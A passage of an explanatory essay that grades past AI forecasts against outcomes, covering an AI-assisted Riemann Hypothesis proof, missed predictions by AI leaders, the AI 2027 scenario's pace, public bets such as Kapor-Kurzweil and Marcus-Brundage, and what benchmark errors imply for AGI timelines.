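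The Riemann proof is much stronger evidence. At 17 million lines, it is too long for anyone to read in full. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers ran it through several independent programs, some of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They also confirmed that the statement Alpöge had proved was the Riemann hypothesis itself. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

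The Clay Institute has not decided about the prize. Its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president told the BBC that the rules come from "a pre-AI era". The delay comes from these rules and is not a sign that anyone has found a fault.

Whether AI "solved" the problem depends on how much human help the forecasting question allows. Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude for about six weeks. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. A strict grader could wait for a proof that AI produces without a mathematician's guidance. Even so, a forecaster who expected nothing like this until the 2050s was wrong about something important.

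Hardly anyone expected it. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make such advances, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study had also thought a related result was unlikely by 2030.

A cruder method did better. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a forecast that the AI researcher Christian Szegedy made in 2020. He noted that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. His audience took it as a joke because he had only two data points. His date now looks slightly too late, but one success is little reason to trust a method based on two data points.

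No one can infer from this success when human-level AI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how people in the industry hoped that training AI on answers a computer can check would also make it better at messier work, but during 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening. AI has now done something that researchers expected to come after human-level AI, but it still fails at work they would have expected before it, so their milestones are a poor guide to how much progress is left.

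Klainerman, a mathematician, argues that the creative core of his subject is discovering concepts, not proving theorems. This resembles Benson-Tilsen's view that AI lacks new ideas. A result from May 2026 counts against Benson-Tilsen's view. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, using number theory in a way that many mathematicians found novel enough for a top journal. The evidence is less clear for the ten advances OpenAI announced in August, because researchers in the field then raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work.

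Unlike earlier announcements, OpenAI's October release also includes the number of problems attempted. The manuscripts contain 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, or about one for every 11. That is a remarkable rate for research mathematics if most of the results survive checking, but it also means AI failed on most of the problems it tried.

### Deadlines that optimists missed

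AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. As of September 2026, it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. People who have led AI research or AI companies made the other four. The exact wording of these predictions matters because a grader has to turn a remark into a claim with a deadline.

In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". No AI had reached that level by the end of 2025, at least in the broad sense he seems to have meant. The miss counts against him more than it would against someone who had given it a 10% chance, but since he only said "probably", it doesn't prove that he was overconfident.

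Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months, but he didn't say whose code. The Ledger counts this as a miss for the end of 2025, which is right if he meant code in general. He would have been closer if he meant code at AI companies, so the forecast is hard to score fairly.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger marks this as a miss too. The word "may" is a flaw in the forecast because it makes the claim almost impossible to prove wrong.

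Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the most quoted prediction. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The Ledger tests this by counting radiologists, whose number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The increase refutes his advice, because hospitals needed the doctors he would not have trained. But it doesn't test his claim about ability, since a machine could read scans better than radiologists do and still leave them plenty of work.

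One correct forecast in five is a poor score, but it is more consistent with Todd's kinder view of company leaders than it seems. The Ledger counts a forecast as a miss whether the event comes three months late or never. A forecaster who always predicts events slightly too early will therefore fail every test of this kind, but will still be more useful than one who always predicts them ten years too late.

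Lists of missed deadlines also select for optimists. A 2016 prediction that AI will do something by 2021 can fail in 2021. But if the prediction is for 2054 and AI does it in 2026, no deadline has passed, so the error never makes the list. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has 44 entries, and almost all the misses are forecasts that were too early. The exceptions include Hubert Dreyfus, who was too pessimistic about computer chess in the 1960s. The Archive leaves out successful predictions altogether, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

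The people who compile these lists also choose which part of a forecast to grade. The Archive closed Vinge's forecast in 2023 because he had written "within thirty years" in 1993, although his own range ran to 2030, which has not passed. Keenable grades only the earliest dates in a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave probabilities for a range of dates.

Andrew Ng's 2016 forecasts have been judged both too optimistic and too pessimistic. He wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, either then or "in the near future". The Archive treats "the near future" as five years and lists Ng among the optimists whose predictions failed. Erdil, however, cited Ng's table from the same year as an example of expecting too little from AI.

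### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because Kokotajlo and colleagues included many dates and numbers. Todd reports that their own organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. He considers this one of the best records of any forecast he reviewed.

The percentage measures how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. If the scenario places an event ten months after publication and it takes 12.5 months, the pace is 80%. The scenario was published in April 2025. By October 2026, 18 months later, the world had covered 12.6 to 16.2 months of the scenario, reaching a point that its timeline puts between April and August 2026.

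The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028. Being slightly behind is only weak evidence against the authors' forecasts, because their median dates were later than the scenario's. They underestimated revenue, expecting the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

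One weakness of the grade is that the authors' organisation produced it, and another is that somebody has to decide how much each prediction counts. More importantly, the scenario's first 18 months mostly continue existing trends, while its most disputed claim is that progress will accelerate enormously once AI takes over AI research. Someone who expected the trends to continue without that acceleration would have earned nearly the same grade so far.

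### Bets

A bet fixes the terms in advance, so neither side can choose afterwards what to grade. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, then extended the challenge and eventually lost. Both results were fair, but citing only one can make his skepticism look wiser or more foolish than it was.

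The Ledger's scorecard has one success, which it credits to Yudkowsky. He and Paul Christiano had disagreed over whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky had given this at least a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so neither had said that it would probably happen. If Yudkowsky's figure was 16%, the result was twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's, and someone who had trusted them equally should now put 67% on Yudkowsky's view. That is real support for his view, but far from confirmation.

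In the best-known open bet, made in 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The $20,000 stakes will go to charity. Three judges will each hold a two-hour text conversation with the computer and with each of three people. For Kurzweil to win, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high as two of the people.

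Passing as human under these rules is much harder than doing so in an informal chat, so AI's present skill at conversation doesn't settle the bet. A win for Kurzweil would not show that human-level AI had arrived, because an AI could imitate a person for two hours without being able to do that person's job.

Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, that runs to the end of 2027. It lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000.

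At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if AI has a 91% chance of success (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus could think that AI was 80% likely to manage eight of the tasks and still be right to take the bet. If Marcus wins, the result will therefore show that Brundage was too confident, but it will be much weaker evidence that Marcus's general view of AI was correct.

### From a score to a date

Forecasters who have scored well disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected it by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer either group's date.

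According to Epoch AI, someone may expect human-level AI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they expect fast progress but think it matters less. Erdil's reason was the second, which was an important difference between him and Lifland. The two could agree on next year's scores while their forecasts for human-level AI remained decades apart, because benchmark tasks, like METR's, are tidier than real work.

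There are also fewer independent tests than there appear to be. A forecaster who assumed in early 2025 that AI progress would return to its slower pace from before 2024 would have guessed too low on FrontierMath, programming and time horizons, all because of that one assumption. The 421 respondents' forecasts are not independent of each other either, because most of the respondents read the same news and extended the same charts.

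The forecasts that held up best concern the wider economy. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Many proponents predicted this too, although skeptics sometimes present it as a failure of the proponents' predictions. Revenue forecasts were less accurate, and even people who expected a great deal from AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it. AI companies are still a small part of the economy, so their sales can grow several times over in a year without visibly changing GDP.

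Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years after his forecast. It reached 94% in 13 months, about a fifth of that time. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI in 2050, 24 years away. If their forecast were off by the same proportion, AGI would arrive in about five years, in 2031.

The same correction would have made the accurate forecasts for GDP and employment wrong, and Musk's forecast needs a correction in the opposite direction. Dividing by five makes sense only if human-level AI will arrive the way high benchmark scores did. If it depends on the abilities that AI still lacks in ordinary jobs, the errors on FrontierMath are weak evidence of how wrong the experts are.
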